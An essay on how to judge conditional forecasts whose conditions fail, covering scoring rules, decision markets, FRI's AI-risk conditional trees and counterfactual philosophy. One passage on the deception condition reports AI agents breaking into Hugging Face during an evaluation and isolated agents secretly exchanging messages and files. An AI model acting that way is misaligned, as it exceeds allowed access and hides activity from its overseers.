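# Judging the reasoning behind conditional forecasts whose conditions never occur

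## What is a conditional forecast, and when does it go unscored?

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming that some other event happens. An example is "If it rains today, there is a 70% chance that it rains tomorrow." Rain today is the condition, which logicians call the antecedent, and rain tomorrow is the outcome. Forecasters write the condition as c, its failure as "not c", and the outcome they ultimately care about as U, for "ultimate question". The rain forecast is then written as P(U|c) = 70%, where the vertical bar means "given".

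The 70% carries no opinion about today's weather. Somebody who thinks rain today very unlikely can hold it without contradiction. Nor does it imply that today's rain would cause tomorrow's, since one slow weather front could bring both. (Worlds where a condition arises by itself can differ from worlds where somebody brings it about, which matters a good deal when the condition is a policy and not the weather.)

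A forecaster can add a second number, say 20%, for rain tomorrow if today stays dry. The two numbers make a conditional pair, and the gap between them shows how much the forecaster thinks the condition matters. The forecasting platform Metaculus added pairs in February 2023 because, as its launch post *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains, two people can agree on the chance of each event and still disagree about how the events are related. Suppose two forecasters both put 40% on rain today and 40% on rain tomorrow. One thinks weather fronts move slowly and gives the pair 70% and 20%. The other thinks each day's rain is independent of the last and gives 40% and 40%. Both pairs fit the same unconditional forecasts (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 is also 0.4), so the disagreement shows only in the pairs.

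Conditionals also help people work out what they think. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who hastily puts the probability of some event U at 10%. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely U would be with and without it. Averaging the two estimates for U, weighted by how likely each case is, gives a better-considered 13%.

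A forecaster may also give a rationale, the written reasons for a probability. For the rain, it might be "fronts from the west usually take two days to pass at this time of year." Molly remarks that bare numbers are easy to collect, while getting people to spell out their reasoning is hard. One rationale often has to cover both forecasts in a pair. For instance, according to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the AI forecasting tool the company sells returns both forecasts with a shared rationale.

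### How a forecast earns a score

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. The obvious rule, which awards a forecaster the probability they gave to whatever happened, is not proper. Under that rule, 80% on a correct "yes" earns 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show the problem. The probability of rolling a six is one in six, about 17%, but a forecaster would average 0.72 points by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

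The Brier score, which came out of weather forecasting, is the proper scoring rule with the easiest arithmetic. It is a penalty, so lower is better. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rulebook of a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, gives an example. A forecaster says 70% and the event happens. The forecast was 0.3 too low on "yes" and 0.3 too high on "no", and squaring and adding these errors gives a penalty of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the event had not happened, both errors would have been 0.7 and the penalty 0.98. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

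Whatever probability forecasters believe, they minimize their expected penalty by reporting it. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If they report 90% instead, the penalty is only 0.02 when the event happens but 1.62 when it doesn't, and the expected penalty rises to 0.50. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses a version that counts the error once, so the penalty runs from 0 to 1: (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't, where x is the announced probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then expects a penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The announced probability affects only the first term, which is zero only when x = p.

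Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The choice between the two rules makes little difference to what follows.

A single score shows very little about a forecaster's skill. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% should see the event fail about three times in ten, and each time will score worse than a poor forecaster who said 40%. Metaculus tells its users that scores on individual questions are not very informative and that only totals over many questions are. Each missing score therefore makes a forecaster's skill harder to judge.

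### The called-off bet

When c doesn't occur, the forecast P(U|c) can't be scored. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and today stays dry. We will still see whether it rains tomorrow, but that won't test the forecast, which applied only if it rained today.

The usual answer comes from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. In a 1936 paper, quoted by Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2019) in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, he proposed a logic with three values. A conditional is true if the condition and outcome both occur, false if the condition occurs without the outcome, and null if the condition does not occur. The logic is modelled on a bet. Someone who bets on an outcome "if c" wins or loses only if c happens, and otherwise gets the stake back.

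*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (Gilio, Over and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the bet with a coin. A person who thinks the coin is fair pays 50 cents for a bet on "if someone spins the coin, it comes up heads". They receive a euro if the coin is spun and lands heads, nothing if it lands tails, and their 50 cents back if nobody spins it.

The refund fixes what the price means. Write v for a fair price on a bet that pays 1. Fair means that the expected gain is zero:

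P(c and U) × (1 − v) + P(c and not U) × (0 − v) + P(not c) × (v − v) = 0

The last term, for the called-off case, is zero whatever the price. If P(c) is above zero, solving the rest for v gives v = P(c and U) / P(c), the textbook formula for the conditional probability P(U|c). In the rain example, P(c and U) is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.70 again.

The forecaster has a reason to say 70% only if the bookmaker refunds the stake when today is dry, because any other rule changes the question. If the bookmaker keeps the stake, a failed condition counts as a loss, and the fair price drops to 28 cents, the probability that it rains on both days. If the bookmaker pays out instead, the fair price rises to 88 cents, since the bettor wins whenever today is dry (60%) or both days are wet (28%). Logicians have long known this second reading as the "material conditional". Égré and colleagues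 illustrate its oddity with the sentence "if John was in Paris yesterday, then he will be in Milan tomorrow", which comes out true merely because John was not in Paris.

The same argument applies to scores. If a scorer applies the Brier penalty when c happens and no penalty when it doesn't, the forecaster's expected penalty is the ordinary one multiplied by P(c). Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which report minimizes the penalty, so the best report is still P(U|c). To ask a conditional question honestly, the scorer therefore has to accept annulment, the removal of a forecast from scoring because its condition failed.

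Leaving a forecast unscored when its condition fails does weaken the incentive to be accurate, though. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% raises their expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50 on GJ Open's scale, where lower is better. That expected penalty of 0.08 falls to 0.032 if the condition has a 40% chance of occurring, and to 0.0008 if it has a 1% chance, which is too little to justify much research. If the condition has no chance of occurring, the incentive disappears. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) notes that when a forecaster gives the condition probability zero, de Finetti's two standard tests of coherence, one using bets and the other Brier penalties, place no restriction on the conditional forecast.

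When the condition fails, Gilio and colleagues give the conditional the value P(U|c), the person's own probability, instead of leaving it null, so that the conditional's possible values are 1, 0 and P(U|c). This works well for building a logic of compound conditionals, but it doesn't help with scoring. The number comes from the forecaster, so every annulled forecast would get a perfect score.

Forecasting platforms follow the refund rule closely. On GJ Open, a conditional question whose condition does not occur is "voided and not scored". Metaculus splits each pair into a parent question (the condition) and a child question (the outcome). In an example from Metaculus's general FAQ, the parent asks whether it will rain today and the child asks whether it will rain tomorrow. It rains today, so the parent settles as "yes" and the platform immediately annuls the forecast that assumed a dry day.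 The next day is dry, so the child settles as "no" and the remaining forecast is scored like any other yes/no question. The launch post gives a business example. Its parent asked whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and its child asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet still dropped below $1 trillion, only the 44% would be scored, and the 56% would be dropped along with the reasoning behind it.

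### How many scores go missing

A pair always yields one score once both of its questions settle, but that score is usually for the likelier branch. People often ask conditional questions because they want to know about the unlikely branch, such as a war, a default or an unexpected treaty.

If ten questions each have a condition with a 20% chance of occurring, an average of two will be scored. If the conditions are independent, there is an 11% chance that none will be scored and a 38% chance that at most one will. An organiser would need fifty such questions to expect ten scores, which is still a small number for judging a forecaster.

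A forecast that depends on a chain of conditions is even more likely to go unscored. Suppose a forecast applies only if three events all happen, and each has a 40% chance given the ones before it. The chance that all three happen is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, so only about one in sixteen such forecasts would be scored. Such chains appear in conditional trees, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) define in *Conditional Trees* as simplified Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) of forecasting questions.

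A forecast can lack a score because its condition failed or because its outcome is decades away. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions about risks from AI, opened in August 2024 and has an end date of 1 July 2100. Many of the forecasters will not live to see their scores, which will come too late to inform decisions made this decade. The forecasts will still be scored eventually if the platform survives and the conditions hold.

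Other outcomes, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to score the forecast. Someone who believes that extinction by a given date has a 10% chance can be penalized only in the 90% of worlds where people survive. Under the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, their expected penalty for announcing a probability x is 0.9 × x², which is smallest at x = 0. The scoring rule is no longer proper, because this forecaster does best by announcing 0% instead of 10%. A failed condition doesn't create this incentive, because it cancels the penalty for "yes" and "no" alike. Metaculus warns question writers about the reverse problem, in which a question can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled, and says this creates bad incentives.

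All of these problems can affect one forecast, such as the probability of human extinction by 2100 if no arms treaty exists by 2035. A treaty in 2034 would void the forecast. Without a treaty, the wait is another sixty-five years, and if humans go extinct, no one will be left to score the forecast. Waiting longer, or asking about an earlier warning sign, could in principle help with the distance in time and the lack of a scorer. But waiting does not help when the condition fails, because once 2035 has passed with a treaty in force, no one can ever observe what would have happened without one (the unrealised branch).

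### When the forecast itself closes the branch

The conditions so far have failed by chance, but often a condition fails because someone acted on the forecast. The clearest case is a decision market, a scheme for choosing among actions by forecasting their results. In the design described in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), each possible action has its own conditional market, and a decision rule picks an action based on the forecasts. If the rule always takes the action with the best forecast, it annuls the markets for all the others. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the unselected actions then become counterfactual, and no strictly proper scoring rule can evaluate forecasts about them. A trader who wants an action dropped can therefore forecast a bad result for it and, if it is dropped, never have that forecast scored.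 One known fix is to choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of selection. The decision maker must then sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as worse, which is hard to accept when the decision has real consequences.

Ordinary advice has the same structure without the market. Suppose a health agency asks two forecasters how likely its hospitals are to overflow if it lifts a restriction. One says 70% and writes three careful pages, and the other says 10% and writes a paragraph. Because the agency believes the first, it keeps the restriction, so the condition fails and neither forecast can be scored for accuracy. Acting on the 70% forecast may have spared the city a disaster, or it may have kept schools shut unnecessarily.

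## How are conditional trees used for AI risk, and how much of a tree can be scored?

The fullest attempt to forecast AI risk with conditional questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers asked people who think about AI risk which earlier events would change their minds about the ultimate question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. FRI would count this as having happened if the world population fell below 5,000 and AI was a proximate cause.

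### How the researchers found their conditions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. These experts leaned towards worry, with 13 of the 21 putting the risk of extinction above 10% and only one putting it below 1%. The researchers chose the superforecasters partly because all three put the risk below 10%.

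Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction by 2100, then brainstormed events that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one and gave their new probability if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, so most interviews produced a single path of events, each raising the probability of extinction further. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

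Interviewees had to consider each event at least 10% likely. This gives a little protection against branches that will never occur, because an interviewee could apply the 10% to each event given the one before it, and a path of three events at that minimum has only a one in a thousand chance. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, likelier ones, and suspected that their own technique encouraged this. In their notes, they regret not asking for each event's probability during the interview.

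A team of question writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though some never got full resolution criteria. One expert worried about AI taking away large numbers of people's control over their own lives. The written question resolves "yes" if any of five events happens by 2030, such as AI systems stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, or cutting off more than 10% of a country's population from all or part of the internet for three months. The writers sometimes adjusted a question to make a "yes" more probable. That helps with scoring, but a looser condition may no longer describe the event the expert had in mind.

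### The two rounds of forecasting

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The experts had less time, so five FRI colleagues and collaborators who knew their views well ranked the questions for them. Thirteen questions went forward, including two popular ones from Metaculus and two that the researchers drew at random from the low-rated half to check the filter. The stand-ins were poor guides to the experts' views. One of the random picks, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, came second when real experts rated the questions for 2030. A later survey of the superforecasters added two more of the study's own questions.

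In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, so each question had answers from four to six experts. For each question, respondents gave the probability of the condition, P(c), and the probability of extinction if the condition occurred, P(U|c). They didn't have to state P(U|not c), because it follows from those two numbers and the respondent's overall probability of extinction.

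The superforecasters' overall probability averaged 0.25% and the experts' 16.8%. Every expert in the survey was fairly worried about AI and every superforecaster was sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of prior opinion. Its main purpose was to rank the questions by how much a forecaster would learn about extinction from their answers, and the study's questions did better on that measure than popular questions from forecasting platforms.

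These are the eight conditions for 2030, with the average probability that each group gave them:

| Condition, by 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their assets, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 37% | Numerical thresholds, with no named judge |
| Deep learning revenue at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 | 33% | 17% | Figures from any one of four market research firms |
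| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible and fairly cheap | 39% | 25% | A panel of virologists and synthetic biologists |
| An AI system from a top lab behaves deceptively | 32% | 66% | An official inquiry, an expert panel or the lab's own report |
| AI enters the control of nuclear weapons, or becomes a main worry of nuclear experts | 18% | not asked | Statements by officials, with an expert panel for part of it |
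| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 43% | 57% | The Long Now Foundation |
| An AI arms race with no dominant actor | 39% | 38% | Spending and market data, with an expert panel for part of it |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale | 35% | 54% | A company executive, a survey of chief executives or sales data |

### Following one branch

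A conditional tree starts with the current probability for the ultimate question and splits at each condition into "yes" and "no". Each path ends with a revised probability for that question. McCaslin and colleagues introduce the idea through an example with invented numbers, in which learning that someone is vaccinated halves their probability of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5.

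The superforecasters' tree for AI starts at 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. The figure is higher because the tree comes from a follow-up survey of seven of them in early 2024, and two had raised their estimates a good deal in the meantime. The follow-up asked them to judge combinations of four conditions. The simplified tree has two splits. The first is whether extinction-level pathogens become feasible by 2030. The second is whether, by 2050, AI kills more than a million people without any human intending it and the world responds ineffectually.

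The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both conditions would occur, and in that case their probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%, a factor of 6.6. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives a 0.175% probability that both conditions occur and extinction follows, which is nearly a fifth of the total risk. The forecast for this branch will probably never be scored, because the two conditions are unlikely to occur together.

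The tree with two splits contains seven probabilities: one for the first condition, two for the second (one for each outcome of the first) and four for extinction. Only one path through the tree can occur, so at most three of the seven can be scored. The tree with all four conditions contains 31 probabilities, of which at most five can be scored. Those five include only one of the sixteen extinction forecasts.

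The scores also arrive decades apart. The probability of the pathogen condition can be scored soon after 2030. The link from pathogens to AI-caused deaths can be scored in the early 2050s, allowing up to two years for a panel to judge the world's response. The link to extinction has to wait until 2100, unless extinction comes first. (A threshold of 5,000 people does allow for survivors, but they are unlikely to be keeping score.)

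Scoring the earlier links is therefore the only way to test any of the tree's conditional reasoning within most of the forecasters' lifetimes. But the main survey linked each condition directly to extinction, not to other conditions, so forecasts linking intermediate events exist only for the four conditions in the follow-up. For the rest, FRI can score only P(c) in 2030, which is an ordinary unconditional forecast. Someone could predict all eight conditions correctly without knowing how they affect the risk of extinction.

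### How many "if yes" branches will survive

The superforecasters' probabilities for the eight conditions add up to 2.55. By their own estimate, then, about 2.6 of the eight will occur and about 5.4 won't, so roughly two thirds of the "if yes" forecasts will lapse. This sum holds whether or not the conditions are independent. (If they were independent, there would be a 4% chance that none of them occurred. They probably aren't, since fast AI progress would make several of them likelier together, and that makes both very low and very high counts more probable.)

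The experts gave forecasts for seven of the eight conditions and expected 2.9 of them to occur, while the superforecasters expected 2.4 of the same seven. These totals are surprisingly close given how far apart the groups are on extinction, but the groups disagreed about particular conditions. For example, the experts thought deceptive AI was twice as likely as the superforecasters did.

I would treat "two thirds" as a rough figure, because the probabilities behind it weren't very stable.

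The superforecasters first spent a minute on each of the seven questions that came out of the interviews and gave them an average probability of 24%. Two months later, with more time, the average was 30.5%, which raises the expected number of occurrences from 1.7 to 2.1. The correlation between the early and late answers was only 0.37.

Averages also hide who is making the boldest forecasts. The condition about AI shutting people out of voting, travel and so on had the highest value of all the 2030 questions for the superforecasters, almost entirely because of one person. This respondent made the most striking conditional forecast in the set, putting extinction at 0.1% overall and 10% if the condition occurred, but gave the condition only a 0.5% chance. The other seven gave it an 18% chance on average, and on average hardly changed their forecasts of extinction if it occurred. If the condition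 fails, that one respondent's implied probability of extinction falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and no realistic amount of evidence could tell those two numbers apart.

The study also recorded little of the experts' reasoning. The interviewers did not ask whether a condition would cause extinction or merely be a sign of danger. This came up when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum and a reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts' average estimate of the risk nearly doubled if AI shut people out in this way. Such an event might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have expected this kind of event to provoke little useful reaction. It added that a similar group in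 another of its projects thought warning shots involving mass deaths or heavy damage would lower the risk. These explanations are sensible, but they are guesses because the survey produced numbers without rationales.

### Who decides whether a condition has occurred

A condition can also go unscored because nobody rules on it. The pathogen condition needs 60% of a panel of experts to agree that someone could create an extinction-level pathogen within the next 70 years, and 30% to agree that it could cost less than $5 million. If nobody convenes the panel, neither half of the pair can be scored. Some of the questions that didn't reach the main survey depend on even fewer people. One would resolve as "yes" if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was at least 90% confident that a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI existed.

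As of October 2026, the 2030 deadline is more than three years away, so most of the conditions cannot have failed yet. The revenue condition is an exception because it requires revenue to double over every two-year period, so it could fail after a single period in which revenue doesn't double.

The deception condition has arguably been met already. It can be met if a top lab's system does something its designers didn't intend and a resulting inquiry reports that the system may have deceived its developers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board. The question counts even passive concealment as deception, so a judge would have to decide whether the agents were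 concealing anything from OpenAI. The condition can also be met if a top lab publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its own state-of-the-art systems. The wording sets no minimum harm and doesn't exclude behaviour in tests, so a lenient judge could have said "yes" long ago.

The same incident may also have met a condition with a deadline of 2050. That condition is met if an AI system that cost at least $5 million seeks power and its developers then try to disable it. Autonomous hacking is on the list of power-seeking behaviours, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents after the attack. If containing them counts as trying to disable the system, a condition to which the superforecasters gave 38% was met 24 years before its deadline. The "if yes" forecasts would then apply and the "if no" ones would be void, but the "if yes" forecasts still couldn't be scored until 2100.

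### The public version on Metaculus

FRI put part of the study on Metaculus so that more people could forecast it. The series includes the ultimate question, four of the most informative conditions, and a conditional pair linking each condition to extinction. The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and by October 2025 the 76 people who had answered it put the chance at 2%. That is between the estimates of the study's two groups, but much closer to the superforecasters' estimate.

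Two of the four conditions have a 2030 deadline. In January 2025, the community gave 7.9% on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the condition about AI shutting people out. In September 2025, it gave 40% on Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), after a 20-point move in a week. Based on these probabilities, the expected number of the two conditions that will occur is about 0.5. Most likely, neither will occur and both "if yes" forecasts will go unscored. The probabilities also come from small crowds, with 16 forecasters on the first question and 29 on the second.

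The other two conditions run to 2050. One is the condition about developers shutting down an AI system because it seeks power. As of October 2024, twelve forecasters gave it a 70% chance on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, while the study's superforecasters gave 38% and its experts 54%.

The remaining question changed when it moved to Metaculus. In the study, the condition was that AI kills more than a million people *and* the response is inadequate, which the superforecasters thought 6% likely. The public version, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), covers only whether the response would then be inadequate, and its community forecast was 69% in December 2024. The two numbers don't conflict, because the Metaculus forecast is conditional on the million deaths. But if AI never kills a million people, the Metaculus question has no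 answer, and it seems that both halves of a conditional pair built on it would lapse instead of one.

### Conditions on the pace of AI

Two forecasts from 2026 attach conditions to the arrival of advanced AI. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its timelines on the assumption that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption is a reasonable way to separate a technical forecast from a political one, but a deliberate slowdown could easily annul the forecast. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and in September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

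Read strictly, the condition has already failed, because the labs chose to go slower than they could have. On a looser reading it still holds, because a delay of a few weeks is too small to matter over several years. Somebody would have to specify how much deliberate slowing counts, ideally before anyone knows when the technology arrives. Otherwise, if it arrives late, the forecasters can point to the pauses. They might well be right, but nobody could observe how fast progress would have been without the pauses.

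FRI's June 2026 panel report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a condition with a clear deadline, which is that most panelists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The report defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If the condition is met, the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 estimate means an even chance of AGI by that year only if the condition is met. If one person held both median expert views, they would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

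Here the condition and the outcome are settled together. If most of the panel agrees in 2035 that AGI exists, the condition has been met and the forecast of the date can be scored at once. If there is no AGI, the forecast stays open until 2100 and is then annulled. Early scores are therefore misleading. A forecaster whose median is 2050 can be scored before then only if AGI arrives earlier than that, so any such score will show that they guessed too late, however good their reasoning was. A majority of the panel also decides whether the condition has failed, and by 2100 the panel will need almost entirely new members.

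## What would make a forecast about an unrealised branch correct?

When a condition fails, there is no outcome to check the forecast against, so a judge has to compare it with something else. The right comparison depends on what the forecast meant. "If X happens, Y has a 25% chance" can mean two things while X could still happen, and people often restate it in yet another way once X has failed.

On the observational reading, written P(Y|X), the forecast is about worlds in which X comes about by itself, along with everything that tends to accompany it. On the interventional reading, written P(Y|do(X)) in Judea Pearl's notation, the forecast is about what follows if somebody brings X about from outside. The backward-looking claim, "if X had happened, Y would have happened", is about one particular history in which X did not happen, and the person making it can use what they have learned since.

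### How one rationale can be both right and wrong

Imagine 1,000 AI labs, each of which may pause its training this year and may have a serious accident afterwards. Each lab first runs private safety tests, and the results affect both the decision to pause and the risk of an accident. These numbers are invented:

| Test results | Labs | Labs that pause | Accidents if they pause | Accidents if they don't |
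|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 200 | 160 | 30% | 60% |
| Reassuring | 800 | 40 | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who can't see the test results is asked how likely an accident is if a given lab pauses. Of the 200 labs that pause, 50 have accidents (48 with alarming results and 2 with reassuring ones), so P(Y|X) is 25%. Of the 800 that carry on, 100 have accidents (24 with alarming results and 76 with reassuring ones), which is 12.5%. The forecaster writes, "Labs pause when their tests have frightened them, so a pause means an accident is twice as likely."

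Now suppose a regulator orders all 1,000 labs to pause, whatever their tests showed. Accidents follow at 60 of the labs with alarming results and 40 of the others, so P(Y|do(X)) is 10%. If the regulator forbade pausing, the figure would be 20%. Pausing halves the risk at every lab, even though labs that choose to pause have twice the risk of those that don't. The forecaster's rationale is correct on the observational reading, but a regulator who took it as advice would do the wrong thing.

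The table alone is not enough to judge the backward-looking claim. Suppose one lab carried on and had an accident, and we want the probability that it would have had one if it had paused. Of the hundred labs that carried on and had accidents, 24 had alarming results, so the chance that this lab did too is 24%. If the lab's luck could have turned out differently after a pause, the probability of an accident is 0.24 × 30% + 0.76 × 5%, or 11%. But pauses may work only by preventing some of the accidents that would otherwise happen. In that case they prevent half of those accidents, and the probability is 50%. Both answers fit the table, and we couldn't tell which is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

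*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) works through a similar calculation for a student's exam. Given what was observed about the actual student, the probability of passing in the counterfactual world is about 18%. Also making the student attend class in that world raises it to about 24%. The observation has to come before the intervention. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) criticises Pearl's 2009 book for using inconsistent notation for such cases, but notes that the ambiguity is harmless if there is no observation to take into account, which is rarely the case for a judge looking back on a failed condition.

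### "No aligned AGI"

A question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the readings. Its condition is that no aligned AGI exists by 2070. "Aligned" roughly means that the system has the aims its developers intended. The superforecasters gave this condition a 34% chance, and on average they multiplied their probability of extinction by 0.8 if it occurred. It was the only condition in the main survey that lowered their estimate on average. The experts gave the condition a 46% chance and multiplied their probability by 1.5.

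The superforecasters' answer could rest on sound reasoning, even though failing to build an aligned AGI sounds like bad news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the condition as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist. Suppose a forecaster divides the condition's 34% probability into a 25% chance of no AGI at all and a 9% chance that AGI exists but none of it is aligned. If they put the risk of extinction at 0.02% in the first case and 0.7% in the second, the weighted average is 0.2%. Dividing this by an overall extinction probability of 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, gives a multiplier of exactly 0.8.

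For their total to add up, the same invented forecaster must put extinction at about 0.28% if an aligned AGI does exist. So they think a world with only unaligned AGI is two and a half times as dangerous as a world with an aligned one. They would strongly object if a government cited their 0.8 as a reason to cut alignment research. The 0.8 reflects what they would infer from the absence of aligned AGI. It doesn't measure the effect of preventing aligned AGI, which would depend on the method. Banning AGI altogether would have very different effects from stopping alignment research while the labs carried on.

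To count as an aligned AGI under the resolution criteria, a system must score well on a set of exam-style questions and a programming test, pass the best available alignment tests, and convince leading safety researchers that it isn't merely pretending to be aligned. The capability tests require much less than many people mean by AGI. A forecaster who read the criteria closely might picture a 2070 full of very capable systems that researchers don't trust, while another might picture a 2070 with little advanced AI. Their multipliers could differ greatly even if they agreed about how dangerous each world would be.

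### From "if it happens" to "if it had happened"

Once the condition has failed, people restate the forecast using "would have". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that it sounds wrong to say "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced," but fine to say that Leland would have danced if Bob had. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a speaker warns a friend, "If you go in you will get hurt." The friend stays outside and the roof collapses. The speaker then says that the friend would have got hurt and claims credit for the forecast by adding "I told you so."

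Most people would let the speaker have the point. The forecast had a condition that failed, and yet an event that everybody could see nearly settled the matter. (AI forecasts seldom get a collapsing roof.)

Changing the grammar can also change the claim, though, as philosophers usually illustrate with the assassination of President Kennedy. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because we know that somebody killed him. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because as far as we know Oswald acted alone. Philosophers credit the pair to Ernest Adams, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, his 1970 sentences were slightly different. He contrasted the justified "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" with the unjustified "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy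 is alive today".

In both pairs, we evaluate the "didn't" sentence by keeping everything we now know, including Kennedy's death, and revising our opinion about who fired. For the "hadn't" sentence, we start before the shot, remove it, and work out what would have followed.

Suppose somebody had said in early November 1963, "If Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, there is a 2% chance that someone else will." After the assassination, we would naturally restate this as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, there is a 2% chance that someone else would have." It would be absurd to mark the forecaster down because we now know Kennedy was killed, and so someone else almost certainly did it if Oswald didn't.

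Restating a forecast as a counterfactual is more misleading when the forecast was observational. "If the lab pauses, there is a 25% chance of an accident" becomes "if the lab had paused, there would have been a 25% chance of an accident." Most people would read this as a claim about the effects of pausing. The forecaster did not make that claim, and 25% would be far too high for it.

### Is there a fact for the forecast to match?

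On the views of de Finetti and Adams, nothing would make a forecast about an unrealised branch correct. De Finetti held that a conditional whose condition fails has no truth value, just as a called-off bet has no winner. Cantwell (2006) defends a version of this view in *Indicative conditionals*. Adams went further and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, denied that conditionals could be true or false at all. The attraction of the view is clear if we consider a coin that nobody spins. It seems pointless to ask whether it would have landed heads, since nothing about the coin or the room settles it. On this view, a conditional forecast expresses how strongly somebody believes in the outcome when they suppose that the condition holds.

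On this view, some annulled forecasts are still better than others. Adams separated justified conditionals from unjustified ones, and a judge can ask whether the evidence at the time supported 70% or 10%. Edgington (2008) extends this approach to "would have" conditionals, comparing "if she catches the four o'clock train she will be here by five" with its past-tense counterpart. The judge has to assess the evidence and the reasoning, and can never say that the forecast turned out right. Cases like the roof are awkward for this view because the speaker seems to have been right as well as reasonable.

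Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, by contrast, gave "would have" conditionals truth values. Stalnaker applied his 1968 account to ordinary "if" sentences as well. The judge considers a situation where the condition holds but as little else as possible differs from the actual one, then checks whether the outcome follows. *Indicative Conditionals* gives the example of a warning that you will get an electric shock if you touch a certain wire. You leave it alone. Whether the warning was true depends on facts such as whether the wire was live and whether you were insulated. An electrician can check these facts afterwards, so the account is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge unrealised branches.

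Social conditions are harder to judge than wires, because it is unclear which facts should stay the same. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck it, it would have lit" depends on the match being dry and the room having oxygen. But the judge can't keep all the other facts, because one of them is that the match didn't light. W. V. Quine's example is Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness fixed, and catapults if we keep his weapons fixed. As Starr points out, Stalnaker and Lewis's theory is specific enough to settle which inferences are valid, but not to solve Goodman's problem.

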